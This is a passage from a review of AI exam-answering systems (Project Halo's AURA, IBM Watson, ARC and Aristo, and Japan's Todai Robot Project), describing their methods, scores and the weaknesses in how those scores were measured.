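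To describe a cell in AURA, a biologist draws a diagram, placing boxes for "cell", "chromosome" and "ribosome" on the screen and linking them with relations from a fixed list, such as "has part". AURA converts the diagram into logical statements about every cell. If the biologist leaves out obvious details, AURA fills some of them in by assuming that two similar-looking items are the same. This can produce errors, but Gunning and colleagues found that it rarely did. Other parts of the program handled equations, tables and chemical reactions. The part for textbook diagrams had not been built yet, so people had to enter the information in them by hand.

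AURA also changed who translated the questions. A separate group of users, mostly undergraduates, reworded them in simplified English that the program could convert into logic. In one physics question, a car accelerates from 12 to 25 meters per second in six seconds, and the candidate has to find how far it goes. The reworded version states that a car is driving, gives its initial speed as 12, its final speed as 25 and the duration of the drive as six seconds, and then asks for the distance. AURA correctly answered 111 meters, after the user had labeled every quantity in the problem. Users also split each multiple-choice question into a separate question for each option.

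BBN Technologies, an outside company, ran the evaluation. Experienced AP teachers wrote new questions, and two others graded the answers. These are the results for the knowledge bases built by three experts who had worked with the developers for a long time:

| Subject | Textbook pages | Share of the AP syllabus | New questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 44 | 23% | 47% |
| Physics | 78 | 15% | 36% |
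| Chemistry | 67 | 11% | 18% |

The physics figure comes from a chart in the article, and the text gives it as above 40%. In chemistry, the expert had fitted the knowledge base too closely to practice questions known in advance, and some of the new questions needed step-by-step procedures that AURA could not store.

Gunning and colleagues concluded that in biology and physics AURA was "reaching or nearly reaching" the performance needed to pass the AP test. This conclusion applies only to the selected pages and to questions that people had reworded. The researchers acknowledged that the people rewording the questions knew the right answers and could try another wording when AURA got one wrong. They therefore called the scores an upper bound on what ordinary users would get.

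Rewording the exam questions could noticeably change a program's score. On the biology knowledge bases that newly trained people had built, beginners at asking questions got scores about 20% higher than experts did, because their simplified questions led to the right answer without requiring all of the original reasoning. Gunning and colleagues dismissed the difference as poor experimental control, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare two groups of users. But the result deserves more attention as evidence about hand translation, since the same programs with the same knowledge got noticeably better marks when people asked easier versions of the questions. Halo's specialist panel had been there to prevent this kind of simplification.

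The comparison with the pilot is also less favorable than it looks. Gunning and colleagues wrote that newcomers with little training and limited time reached 40% to 50%, as the AI specialists had in the pilot. But the newcomers' scores came from 50 questions per subject that BBN and SRI had chosen to suit AURA's abilities. This was reasonable for an experiment comparing groups of users, since questions that nobody could answer would have revealed no differences, but it made the scores unsuitable for comparison with the pilot's, which covered a whole exam.

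The evidence that biologists could learn to use the system is better. After 120 hours, one newcomer's knowledge base answered 21% of the selected biology questions. After 300 hours it answered 60%, the same as an expert's after 120 hours. Later, three biologists working together in India built a knowledge base that answered 75% of all the new biology questions, compared with 47% for SRI's expert. By then SRI knew the questions, even if the biologists did not, so this test was probably a little less strict than the first. Clark worked on both Halo and AURA before Aristo, which was meant to learn more of its science from text.

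### One clue inside Watson

Unlike Halo's chemistry exam, *Jeopardy!* usually requires only short reasoning, and its clues can be about anything. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) looked at 20,000 clues and found 2,500 different words for the type of answer wanted, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver". The 200 most common types covered less than half of the clues. Encoding all this knowledge by hand would have been too expensive at Halo's prices.

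IBM's team of about 20 people built DeepQA, a system that proposes many possible answers to a clue and judges them with a large collection of programs. One example Ferrucci and colleagues used to illustrate it was the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Nixon.

DeepQA first analyzes the clue. It looks for the word that gives the type of answer, which here is only "he", so the answer should be a man. It also looks for the part of the clue that the answer would replace, and for relations such as one person pardoning another. If a clue contains two questions, DeepQA tries to answer each separately.

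Next Watson searches a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts. It had no access to the web during play. The search yields several hundred candidate answers, taken from document titles and names in the text. Watson can discard bad candidates later, but it can't recover if the right one is missing. IBM tuned the search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. Watson then cuts the list to about 100 with a quick check, for example of whether each candidate is the right type of thing.

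DeepQA now searches again for each surviving candidate, adding its name to the words of the clue. For Nixon it finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 programs score such evidence in different ways. One counts the words that the sentence shares with the clue, giving rare words more weight. Another looks for matching sequences, such as the date. These two programs give Ford and Nixon nearly the same score because the sentence contains both names. A third compares grammatical structure and scores Nixon higher than Ford because Nixon is the person pardoned.

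Other programs handle places and dates. For a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest border, a simple search favors Bolivia because newspapers often reported a border dispute between Chile and Bolivia. Geographical evidence and more reliable sources support Argentina, the correct answer. Thoreau was one of the two leading candidates for a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, until a program compared the dates and found that Thoreau was born in 1817.

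Finally, DeepQA merges different names for the same answer and combines all the scores into a single confidence, an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. It learned from old questions with known answers how to weight the scores. Watson then decides whether to press the buzzer, based on its confidence and the state of the game. The whole process took two hours on one processor, so IBM spread it over 2,500 processor cores to cut the time to between three and five seconds.

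Watson used methods from both sides of Davis's later argument about surface features. Its word counts are the kind of statistics on wording that he thought would be too weak, but its comparison of grammatical structure and its check on dates go further. Ferrucci and colleagues reported that no single method dominated and that Watson could answer fewer than 2% of clues by database lookup alone.

### Precision, confidence and the champions

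A contestant who answers wrongly loses the value of the clue, so players need to know when not to answer. IBM therefore measured the share of clues the system chose to answer and its precision, the proportion of those answers that were right. The system answered whenever its confidence was above a threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer answers but, if the confidence estimates are any good, higher precision. Plotting precision against the share answered at each threshold produces a curve.

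Suppose a system could answer 40% of all clues correctly. If its confidence estimates were perfect, it would answer those clues first, so that

precision at 50% answered = 40 / 50 = 80%

If a system gets 40% right when it answers every clue and its confidence is meaningless, it will also get about 40% right when it answers only the clues it is most confident about. A curve of its accuracy against the share of clues answered would be flat. Two systems with the same exam score can therefore perform very differently when they can choose which clues to answer. Most exams don't measure how reliable a system's confidence is, although this matters in any job where a wrong answer does more harm than "I don't know".

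IBM estimated that a champion-level contestant had to answer about 70% of clues with more than 80% precision. After four weeks of adaptation, IBM's existing question-answering system, PIQUANT, got 13% of 500 clues right when it answered all of them. On the 5% of clues with its highest confidence scores, its precision was only 47%. By the end of 2008, DeepQA had reached about 70% precision when answering 70% of clues, and by 2010 its precision at that rate was about 85%. IBM measured these results on held-out clues.

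To compare Watson with human champions, Ferrucci and colleagues plotted the winners of nearly 2,000 games. On average, these winners answered 40% to 50% of the clues, with 85% to 95% precision. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered an average of 62% of the clues, with 92% precision. Watson's curve passed through the winners' points on the plot, and IBM described its performance as human expert level.

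The two sets of figures measure slightly different things, as Ferrucci and colleagues pointed out. Watson's curve shows what it could answer with nobody competing for the buzzer. A champion's 45% counts only the clues on which that person pressed first, and the champion probably knew many others. The plot therefore understates how much the champions knew. Its effect on their precision is less clear, since they may have been slower or less sure on the clues where they didn't press first.

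### The buzzer and the answers

On the show, contestants have to wait to buzz in until the host finishes reading the clue and a light comes on. Anyone who presses too early is locked out for half a second. The first to press after the light gets to answer, so when several contestants know the answer, the result depends on reaction time.

A rough calculation shows how much buzzer speed matters. Suppose three contestants each know 70% of the answers, independently of one another. If they are equally fast, each answers about 32% of the clues. If one always buzzes first on the clues they know, that contestant answers 70% and the other two about 14% each. In practice, champions tend to know the same easy answers, which makes speed even more important.

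A machine can press a button quickly and with very consistent timing, so this rule probably favored Watson whenever it had an answer ready. In 2010 it won 64% of its practice games against former contestants. In February 2011 it won the televised match against Jennings and Brad Rutter, another champion. The curves are better evidence about question answering than the match, because they leave out the buzzer and cover thousands of clues. IBM had warned that a few games would not be statistically meaningful, particularly because players can bet large sums on single clues.

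The show's content also suited a search system. Jennifer Chu-Carroll and James Fan of the IBM team found that most *Jeopardy!* answers are titles of Wikipedia articles. A system can then answer a clue by finding the right article and giving its title, without composing anything. Choosing among millions of titles is far harder than choosing among five options, but easier than answering a question whose answer could be any sentence. Even a simple text search that took candidate answers from document titles did better across the full set of clues than a system that looked up related names in a database. However, the text search estimated its confidence poorly, and it was only slightly more accurate on the clues it was most confident about than on the full set.

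IBM and the producers also agreed to leave out clues that use pictures, sound or video, and categories that the host has to explain. Ferrucci and colleagues gave the example of a category in which "vain" stands for Virginia and Indiana, after their postal abbreviations, VA and IN. A human contestant can learn such a rule from one spoken sentence, but without these categories the show didn't test whether Watson could.

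### What the builders claimed

Barker and colleagues drew a fairly broad conclusion from the Halo pilot, that researchers can quickly build systems that "perform competently in scientific domains". The exam supports this for one well-chosen part of one science, with people translating the questions. It didn't test whether the method would work for other material, and AURA's 18% in chemistry suggests that results could be poor even on a similar syllabus. The Kurzweil Library's *Allen claims success in work on computers that can reason* reports that Vulcan's project manager, Noah Friedland, went much further and suggested that the technology might replace the third of Amazon's workers who handled customer service. Customers write in ordinary English and often leave out important facts, and the exam didn't test whether the system could handle such questions without people to translate them.

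IBM had good evidence for its claim about *Jeopardy!* itself. It also claimed more broadly that DeepQA could serve as a foundation for question answering in other fields, including health care and business. Ferrucci and colleagues tested this on questions from TREC, a series of public evaluations in which systems answer simpler factual questions from a collection of documents. Each system's score depended closely on whether its builders had worked on that test. PIQUANT, which IBM had developed largely for TREC, got about 33% there but 13% on *Jeopardy!* clues. In 2010 DeepQA got 51% on TREC questions before adaptation. After the team added components made for TREC and retrained the scoring, it got 67%, nearly the same as on new *Jeopardy!* clues.

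This supports the claim that engineers could adapt DeepQA to a new test. In an earlier trial, they selected and added the components in only a few weeks, and the adapted system did better than the systems built for TREC. But until they did that work, switching from one kind of short factual question to another had lowered the score considerably. Ferrucci and colleagues called the trial "just one adaptation experiment", and both tests had short answers that someone could mark right or wrong. Many questions in cancer care, where IBM later tried to use Watson, have no such answers.

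## Project reports: Aristo and the school science exams

The programs in the Allen AI Science Challenge had to read exam questions exactly as the examiners wrote them. The Allen Institute for AI ran this four-month contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, until February 2016. Contestants had to finish their programs using a smaller set of questions before the institute released the final 2,283 eighth-grade multiple-choice science questions. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that the best program got 59.31% right, or about 46% after correcting for guessing. The next two got 58.34% and 58.26%.

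The winner, Chaim Linhart, combined 15 statistical models that estimated how likely each option was to be correct. Most of their accuracy came from searching study guides, quiz websites, open textbooks and Wikipedia for passages that matched a question and one of its options. Linhart estimated that search alone could reach 55%. The rest, only about four points, came from shortcuts based on the form of the questions rather than the science, such as the length of the answers, whether the options were numbers, and whether one of them was "none of the above".

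It's harder to say whether search is a shortcut. One question asked how many chromosomes a human body cell contains, and a program that finds "46" in a textbook has found the fact the examiner wanted. Another asked what earthquakes tell scientists about the history of the planet. The right answer was that the continents are continually moving. One of the wrong options was that dinosaurs became extinct about 65 million years ago, which is true and appears in many textbooks. All three winning programs got this question wrong. Their builders agreed that reaching 80% would require deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge.

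### Removing the questions that search could answer

If simple methods can answer over half of an exam, researchers can raise their scores by improving those methods a little, without progress on the harder questions. The institute therefore built the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which Clark, Cowhey and colleagues introduced in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018). ARC has 7,787 questions from American school science tests for grades 3 to 9, about 43% of which come from the 2016 contest.

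Clark and colleagues ran two simple programs on every question. The first searched a collection of web text containing about 50 billion words. It combined the question with each option in turn, looked for the sentence that matched best, and chose the option with the strongest match. The second measured how strongly the words of the question were associated with the words of each option. For two words or short phrases x and y, the association is

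log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur within ten words of each other, and p(x) × p(y) is what that probability would be if x and y were unrelated. If they occur together eight times as often as unrelated words would, the ratio is 8. The program averaged these values over all the pairs and chose the option with the highest average. Turney's synonym program had used much the same idea in 2001.

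A question went into the Easy set if either program answered it correctly. One Easy question asks which property of air a barometer measures. Both programs got it right because the web text has many sentences like "Air pressure is measured with a barometer". Another question asks which property of a mineral someone can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but no sentence in the text says so, and "mineral" occurs unusually often near "hardness", a wrong option. Both programs failed, so the question went into the Challenge set. The Easy set has 5,197 questions and the Challenge set has 2,590.

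None of the other programs that Clark and colleagues tried did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge set. The best scored 27.1%, compared with 25% for random choice, and the margin of error was 2.5 points. On the Easy set, most scored between 50% and 63%.

The filter partly explains these low scores. Nearly all the programs began with a similar text search and then processed the sentences it found. Removing every question that one search program gets right will also remove many that similar programs get right, whether or not the remaining questions are hard in any other sense. When Clark and colleagues gave their search program a different collection of text, it got 20.3% on the Challenge set, which is worse than guessing.

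The two sets don't differ much in grade level either. Grade 8 questions make up 41% of each, and the shares for other grades are also similar. A question is labeled "Challenge" because two particular programs failed it, which doesn't imply that children would find it harder. Davis had argued that the questions that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for people.

The programs mostly had access to the facts they needed. Clark and colleagues also released 14 million science sentences, and a check on a sample of questions suggested that these mentioned knowledge relevant to about 95% of the Challenge questions. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) likewise found that the collection often contained enough supporting text, although simple searches returned irrelevant sentences.

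The difficulty was finding and combining the right facts. For example, one question asks what will prompt an animal's fight-or-flight response, and the answer is competition for food. Some sentences describe competition as a threat and others describe threats as triggering the response, but hardly any connect the two directly. Scores rose during 2018. *Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Reformulation with Background Knowledge* (Musa, Wang and colleagues, 2018) mentions one system at 31.7% and a newer one, which used a language model, at 42.3%.

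### How language models took over Aristo

The institute's own system, Aristo, grew out of Project Halo. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) explain in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that they wanted to avoid the earlier project's mistakes. Aristo therefore had to answer questions exactly as written and acquire most of its knowledge automatically, and it started with elementary science instead of college chemistry.

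By 2019 Aristo consisted of eight programs, called solvers, that each tried to answer the question independently. Another program learned how much to trust each solver and combined their confidence scores, much as Watson had done with its evidence scores. The solvers fell into three families:

- Search and statistics: the two programs that had filtered ARC, and one that linked questions to answers through a list of 5,000 scientific terms.
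- Reasoning: one solver broke sentences into simple facts, such as "Moon orbits planets", and looked for the set of facts that best connected the question to an option. Another judged how well several retrieved sentences together supported an option. A third handled only questions about how more or less of one thing affects another. These were so rare that the team left it out of the results.
- Language models: one solver used BERT and the other used RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on much more text.

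BERT had learned from Wikipedia and about 10,000 books by predicting missing words and judging whether one sentence followed another. The Aristo team then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on about 88,000 questions from English reading exams for Chinese schools, followed by about 9,000 multiple-choice science questions. During a test, the model read each answer option separately, after the question and up to ten sentences that the search solver had found. It gave each option a score, and the solver chose the option with the highest one.

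The table gives the percentage of held-out questions that the main solvers answered correctly. The grade 4, 8 and 12 questions come from New York's Regents exams, and the grade 12 exam covers biology.

| Solver | Grade 4 (109 questions) | Grade 8 (119) | Grade 12 (632) | ARC Challenge (1,172) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 64.5 | 66.6 | 41.2 | not applicable |
| Word association | 66.3 | 69.1 | 47.0 | not applicable |
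| Connected facts | 63.5 | 61.4 | 35.4 | 23.7 |
| Combined sentences | 69.7 | 68.9 | 56.0 | 37.4 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 86.6 | 75.5 | 57.6 |
| RoBERTa | 88.1 | 88.2 | 82.3 | 64.6 |
| All of Aristo | 89.9 | 91.6 | 83.5 | 64.3 |

Aristo's score on the grade 8 questions rose from 36.4% to 73.1% in the project's earlier years, as the team added search, statistics and reasoning. Adding language models then raised it to 91.6%. One of these models, RoBERTa, got 105 of the 119 questions right on its own, and the full system got 109. On the ARC Challenge set, the full system did very slightly worse than RoBERTa.

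On the grade 8 exam, neither of the two solvers in the table that were designed to reason did better than word association. The one that combined sentences did clearly better than word association on the grade 12 questions, but scored 19 points below BERT.

### How much of the exam Aristo took

The team tested Aristo only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams. These are about a quarter of the questions on the grade 8 exam. Another quarter are multiple-choice questions with diagrams, and about half require a written answer, usually about a diagram. By number of questions, then, the correct answers that Aristo demonstrated amount to

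0.25 × 91.6% ≈ 23% of the exam

If Aristo had also guessed on the multiple-choice questions with diagrams, its total would have risen by about 6 points to 29%. The figures are higher for the other two exams, about 40% for grade 4 and 33% for grade 12, because more of their questions are multiple-choice without diagrams.

In New York, students need 65% to pass and 85% to pass with distinction, based on exam marks and laboratory work combined. Clark and colleagues wrote that Aristo would have earned the distinction if the same thresholds applied to the questions it took. Those questions made up a quarter of the paper, and a student couldn't choose to be graded on them alone. Aristo answered them very well, but the result doesn't show how it would have done on the rest.

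The 119 questions are also a small sample. The usual formula for the margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.916 × 0.084 / 119) ≈ 0.05

so the score could easily have been 5 points higher or lower with another set of similar questions. The team's additional test on exams from 2017 to 2019, which weren't in its data sets, makes a lucky draw less likely. Aristo got 93.3% on the grade 8 questions and 92.9% on those for grade 4. The grade 12 result has a margin of only about 3 points because it covers 632 questions.

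Since New York publishes its old exams online, some test questions may have appeared in RoBERTa's web training text, even though the team kept them out of the fine-tuning. This probably mattered little, because BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and books, got only two fewer grade 8 questions right.

Aristo's score and the 2016 contest score come from different questions, so comparing them needs care. The team described the progress as a rise from roughly 60% to over 90% in three years. Aristo's search solver alone got 66.6% on the Regents grade 8 questions, which would have won the contest easily if the questions had been equally difficult. Linhart had estimated that search would score 55% on the contest questions.

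ARC is a better basis for comparison because it includes many of the contest questions, and combining its Easy and Challenge sets removes the effect of the filter. Weighted by the number of test questions in each set, the combined score is about 50% for the search solver and 79.5% for Aristo. This is a large improvement, but smaller than it appears from the headline numbers.

### The team's own tests of the result

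To look for shortcuts, the team retrained RoBERTa to choose from the answer options alone, without the questions or retrieved sentences. This version got 37.8% on grade 8, where guessing would give 25%. The options therefore contain some clues to the right answer, but far too few to explain a score of 91.6%. Song and Park (2026) got a similar 40.5% on ARC questions with three newer models in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*.

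The grade 12 result is more worrying because the answer-only version scored 47.9%, more than half of RoBERTa's normal score and higher than the search solver scored when given the questions. The team suggested that the longer answers in grade 12 contained more clues. However, an answer-only score measures what a model could get from such clues, and the full system may not have relied on them when it also had the question.

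In another test, the team added four wrong options to each question. It took the correct answers to other questions and kept the ones most likely to fool RoBERTa. At first the score fell by more than 40 points. Clark and colleagues considered this unfair, since they had picked the options for their effect on this very model, so they trained it on the eight-option questions and tested it again. Across all the exams, accuracy was then 59.5%, compared with 69.1% on the original four-option questions. (Both figures are low because the team simplified the search step to save computing time.)

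Part of that ten-point drop comes from guessing rather than from the traps, because a guess has one chance in eight of being right instead of one in four. After correcting for guessing, the scores are 59% and 54%, a drop of 5 points. The kind of mistake the model made is more revealing than its average score. Asked what we call the condition of the air outdoors at a certain time of day, the model correctly chose "weather" from the original four options. With eight options, it chose "gradient", which a child who knows the answer would reject without training.

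The team also examined 30 of RoBERTa's 248 errors on a set of development questions. In 17 cases, the search found no sentence that supported the right answer. One of these questions asked for a difference between an eagle and a pelican, and no sentence compared the two birds. Eight errors came from questions that depend on understanding the question itself, where a search is little help. One described a student giving samples of fungus different amounts of garlic and asked for the independent variable, and the model chose the amount of growth.

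The model had good evidence for the right answer but chose another in only four of the 30 wrong answers. The team concluded that Aristo nearly always answers correctly when it has suitable text. That may be true, but the researchers sorted only wrong answers, so their count doesn't show how many correct answers had such support.

Some of the mistakes are unlike a student's. The model had several sentences stating that the Moon takes 27.3 days to orbit the Earth, but when asked roughly how long an orbit takes, it chose 365 days over 30. It also chose "plants require sunlight" over "many plants are beautiful" as an example of an opinion.

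Finally, the team wrote or borrowed questions that test particular skills, and gave them to Aristo without training it on them:

| Skill | Example of what the question requires | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Find the person who is not tall | 94% |
| Conjunction | Find the person who is both big and blue | 98% with two conditions, 80% with five |
| Polarity | Change the answer when "negative effect" becomes "positive effect" | 67.1% |
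| Factuality | Work out that if someone regretted an event, it happened | 66.5% |
| Counting | Keep track of how many objects someone is holding | 6% |

The polarity score is better than it looks, because Aristo had to answer both versions of each question correctly, which guessing would achieve only 25% of the time. Aristo would be unlikely to get these scores by matching each question to a similar sentence, since changing one small word barely changes which sentences match. However, the negation and conjunction questions all followed simple patterns, so a high score on them is weaker evidence of how well Aristo handles ordinary English.

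The counting score probably understates Aristo's ability. It's far below chance because Aristo kept choosing "three", which was rarely correct in that set. Still, one question described Daniel picking up a football, dropping it and getting some milk, and asked how many objects he was holding. A student who gets 92% on grade 8 science can answer that. The team found that Aristo could learn all five skills almost perfectly if trained on them, so the failure probably reflects gaps in its training rather than a limit of the method.

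### The forecast about 80%

The winners of the 2016 contest had expected that scoring 80% would require deeper reasoning. They were right about the methods they had used, since search and word association alone never reached 70% on the grade 8 exam. Even Aristo's earlier combination of search, statistics and reasoning scored only 73.1%.

If the winners meant that someone would have to build a reasoning procedure first, Aristo is strong evidence against them. The solvers with explicit procedures contributed little, and the improvement came from models trained to predict words and then trained further on exam questions. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had a precise enough definition of reasoning to decide how much of it Aristo was doing. The skill tests suggest that it did something more systematic than matching sentences. If so, Aristo partly met the winners' expectation, because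 training produced some of the deeper processing they had in mind.

The winners' forecast was about the contest questions. The closest available match is the full ARC set, on which Aristo scored 79.5%, just short of the forecast's threshold. It scored 87.0% on the Easy set and 64.3% on the Challenge set. In 2019 one could therefore still argue that questions needing more than search remained partly out of reach, though that argument held for only a few years.

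The winners also linked such a score to what might count as true artificial intelligence. This part of the forecast has held up worst, since a system that scored over 90% on the grade 8 questions couldn't reliably count to two.

### ARC after Aristo

ARC no longer separates the leading models. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave 150 Challenge questions to three of Alibaba's Qwen models with extended reasoning turned off. The models got 441 of 450 answers right, or 98%. Two DeepSeek models scored about two points lower. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, treat ARC as one of several tests on which the best models often score near the maximum. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls ARC effectively saturated, with many models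 above human level even on the Challenge set. The questions have been public since 2018, so contamination may account for some of these high scores.

For several years, the Challenge set looked harder than it was because many researchers showed a model each question with one option at a time and compared the resulting scores. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, pointed out that some questions make little sense this way. For example, whether "puppy" is the animal with the greatest mass depends on whether the other options are a chicken and a lizard or a horse and an elephant. Borchmann used a language model to classify the questions and estimated that 31% of the Challenge set has this problem, compared with 21% of the Easy set.

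Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on the Challenge set when it was given the answer options separately and 93% when it was given them together, as a student would be. The model was the same in both cases, so the lower score did not show the limit of its knowledge of science. Developers had been switching to the second method without drawing attention to it, so some of the apparent progress between generations of models came from the change in testing method.

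Aristo also scored each answer option separately. One of the 30 errors was on a question about which object was most likely to float. Aristo picked a hard rubber ball over a table tennis ball because it had found some evidence for each and couldn't compare the two directly. Its 64.3% on the Challenge set may therefore understate the knowledge in its language models, although fine-tuning on thousands of exam questions probably reduced the problem.

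Researchers still use ARC to compare small experimental models. *MIRA* (2026), a paper on the design of language models, tests its models on both sets. It scores each option by the probability the model assigns to its wording, given only the question, so its results aren't directly comparable with the 98% that Yang and Hou's models got by writing out an answer.

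## Project reports: university entrance exams in Japan and China

While Aristo started with science questions for ten-year-olds, a Japanese project of the same period started with the entrance exam of the University of Tokyo, the country's most prestigious university. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) began the Todai Robot Project, named after the university's Japanese abbreviation, in 2011. The "robot" was software that NII wanted to get a high score on the national multiple-choice test by 2016 and to pass the university's own exam by 2021.

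Applicants first take the National Center Test for University Admissions in seven subjects, and those who score about 80% can go on to the university's written exam (Arai and Matsuzaki, 2014, *The impact of A.I. on education*). Noriko Arai, a mathematician, directed the project, and Takuya Matsuzaki worked on its mathematics program.

The choice of a university entrance exam rested on a view of what is hard for computers. In NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), Yusuke Miyao, one of the project's leaders, said that an elementary school exam would be harder for a computer because it relies more on common sense. Miyao gave the example of a question about how long a factory that builds three cars a day needs to build twelve. A computer can calculate integrals far more easily than it can turn that question into a formula.

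Arai also had a reason to be interested in the failures. The project was meant to find out where people still had an advantage over machines, so that schools could teach those skills. In *The Limits of AI*, Kuwahara (2018) reports that Arai said the goal was to show what AI could not do. The project therefore relied heavily on inferring AI's limits from the questions its programs got wrong.

### What people prepared for the machine

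The programs didn't read the exam as a candidate would. Fujita, Kameda and colleagues, in *Overview of Todai Robot Project and Evaluation Framework*, list four kinds of information that people added by hand:

- Structure: labels showing which text was an instruction, an underlined passage or an answer option.
- Formulas: each one rewritten in a standard computer notation.
- Pictures: descriptions in words. For a circuit diagram, the annotators wrote which end of each resistor was connected to the battery and which two resistors were in parallel.
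- Question type: the form of the answer, and which of 90 kinds of knowledge the question required. A program could use this to choose a method.

People helped more in physics and mathematics. According to NII's *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016), a press release on that year's results, people translated the physics questions into a formal language, as Project Halo's engineers had done with chemistry. On the two multiple-choice mathematics papers, they added missing dictionary entries and corrected some of the program's interpretations. The program scored 70 and 59 out of 100, while the average candidate scored 54.4 and 46.5. Without the corrections, it would have scored 43 on both papers, below both averages.

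### Scores on the mock exams

The testing authority published only average scores for the real exam, so the project used mock exams from private companies, which also knew how the scores were distributed. Japanese schools and companies usually report such results as a deviation score, which sets the average at 50 and the standard deviation at 10:

deviation score = 50 + 10 × (score − average) / standard deviation

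In 2016 the history program scored 77 in world history, where the average was 44.8. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 19.8, so the deviation score was 50 + 10 × 32.2 / 19.8, or 66.3. If the scores followed a normal curve, about 5% of candidates scored higher.

The 2013 and 2014 figures below come from a project poster by Arai, Anai and colleagues, *ロボットは東大に入れるか*, and the later ones from NII's release.

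| Subject | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, written | 41.0 | 50.5 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| English, listening | – | – | 40.5 | 36.2 |
| Japanese | 45.9 | 54.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics IA | 51.9 | 46.9 | 64.0 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics IIB | 47.2 | 51.9 | 65.8 | 55.5 |
| Physics | 48.3 | 49.0 | 46.5 | 59.0 |
| Japanese history | 56.1 | 48.2 | 54.8 | 52.9 |
| World history | 55.2 | 56.1 | 66.5 | 66.3 |
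| Politics and economics | 42.2 | 34.3 | – | – |
| Total | 45.1 | 47.3 | 57.8 | 57.1 |

The project changed exam companies between 2014 and 2015. The candidates were also different, so part of the jump in the total score may not be due to changes in the programs.

Whether the robot "passed" depended on the university. In 2013 its total score was below the average candidate's, but it could have got into 404 of Japan's 744 private universities, according to the company that ran the mock exam. By 2016 it had at least an 80% chance of admission to some course at 512 of 584 private universities, but at only 23 of 172 public ones. Its score of 525 out of 950 (55%) was still far too low for the University of Tokyo.

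### Mathematics, history and English

Universities and companies formed separate teams for each subject, and the best team's score counted as the robot's. The programs had little in common.

The mathematics program turned the question into logic and then calculated. It parsed each sentence, combined the sentences' meanings and wrote the result as a formula in set theory. No software could reason efficiently with formulas that general, so the program rewrote them, where it could, as equations and inequalities about real numbers. It solved these with a procedure called quantifier elimination. Suppose a question asks for which values of a there is a real number x that satisfies x² + ax + 1 = 0. The procedure removes x and leaves an equivalent condition on a:

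a² − 4 ≥ 0

So a must be at least 2 or at most −2.

The 2013 program had more trouble reading questions than solving them. Fujita and colleagues found that it solved most questions that consisted largely of formulas, but had trouble with those written entirely in ordinary sentences because it found too many ways to parse them. NII and Fujitsu Laboratories (2013) acknowledged that people had to help with part of the language processing.

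Nagoya University and NII's *東大２次模試の数学で偏差値 76.2を記録！* (2016) describes later improvements to the program, which learned to interpret the same symbols differently depending on the surrounding text and to tell a sentence that states a condition from one that asks a question. On a 2016 mock of the University of Tokyo's written mathematics exam for science applicants, it solved four of the six problems completely, with no human help. It scored 80 out of 120, compared with an average of 30.8, for a deviation score of 76.2. A year earlier, on another company's exam, its deviation score was 44.3, with human help and with full marks assumed for the working.

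History required no such logic. Most of the Center Test's world history questions ask the candidate to pick out a true or false statement. NII's *日本ユニシスがセンター試験模試「世界史Ｂ」で好成績* (2015) shows how a program from the company Nihon Unisys found the false statement about India's Gupta period among these four:

1. The capital was at Purushapura.
2. Kalidasa wrote *Shakuntala*.
3. The monastery of Nalanda was built.
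4. The Hephthalites invaded.

The program used three methods. The first hid the name "Purushapura", searched textbooks and Wikipedia for the missing capital, and found Pataliputra. The second compared the grammatical structure of each statement with that of similar textbook sentences. The third checked how often names occurred close together, an idea the developers took from students who prepare by memorizing which person goes with which event. Each method divided ten points among the options, giving fewer to statements that looked false. The first statement got 3 points, one from each method, and the others got 9 each, so the program correctly chose the first as the false one.

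Search worked well enough to beat about 95% of candidates, but the developers thought it was reaching its limit and that further progress would need common sense. Results were also less stable on the written history exam, where the project's software selected sentences from textbooks and Wikipedia and arranged them into essays. Kuwahara's article describes these essays as better than most students'. The long essay got 9 points out of 26 in 2015, when students averaged 4.3, but only 3 out of 20 in 2016, when the average was 4.6.

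Chinese researchers tried similar methods on the gaokao. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Taking up the Gaokao Challenge*, answered multiple-choice history questions by finding relevant Wikipedia pages, filtering them and judging how well they supported each option. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2017), in *Which is the Effective Way for Gaokao*, compared search with a neural network on such questions. Search did much better when the options were names, and the neural network did better when they were whole sentences. Guo and colleagues concluded that a system taking the real exam would need both.

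According to NTT (2014), the telecommunications company that joined the English team that year, computers were worst at English. In one question, a man says that his father will have surgery the following week, and the test-taker has to choose his friend's reply from options that include "I'm relieved" and "That must be hard". A young child could answer this question, although no textbook covers it. The team's program estimated how natural each reply sounded, using collections of film scripts and methods from dialogue systems. For reading passages, the team's later programs chose the option whose words most closely matched those in the text.

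### The decision to stop

In November 2016 the project gave up on getting into the University of Tokyo. According to The Japan Times, Arai explained that AI did poorly on questions where it had to "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". The total score had hardly changed in a year.

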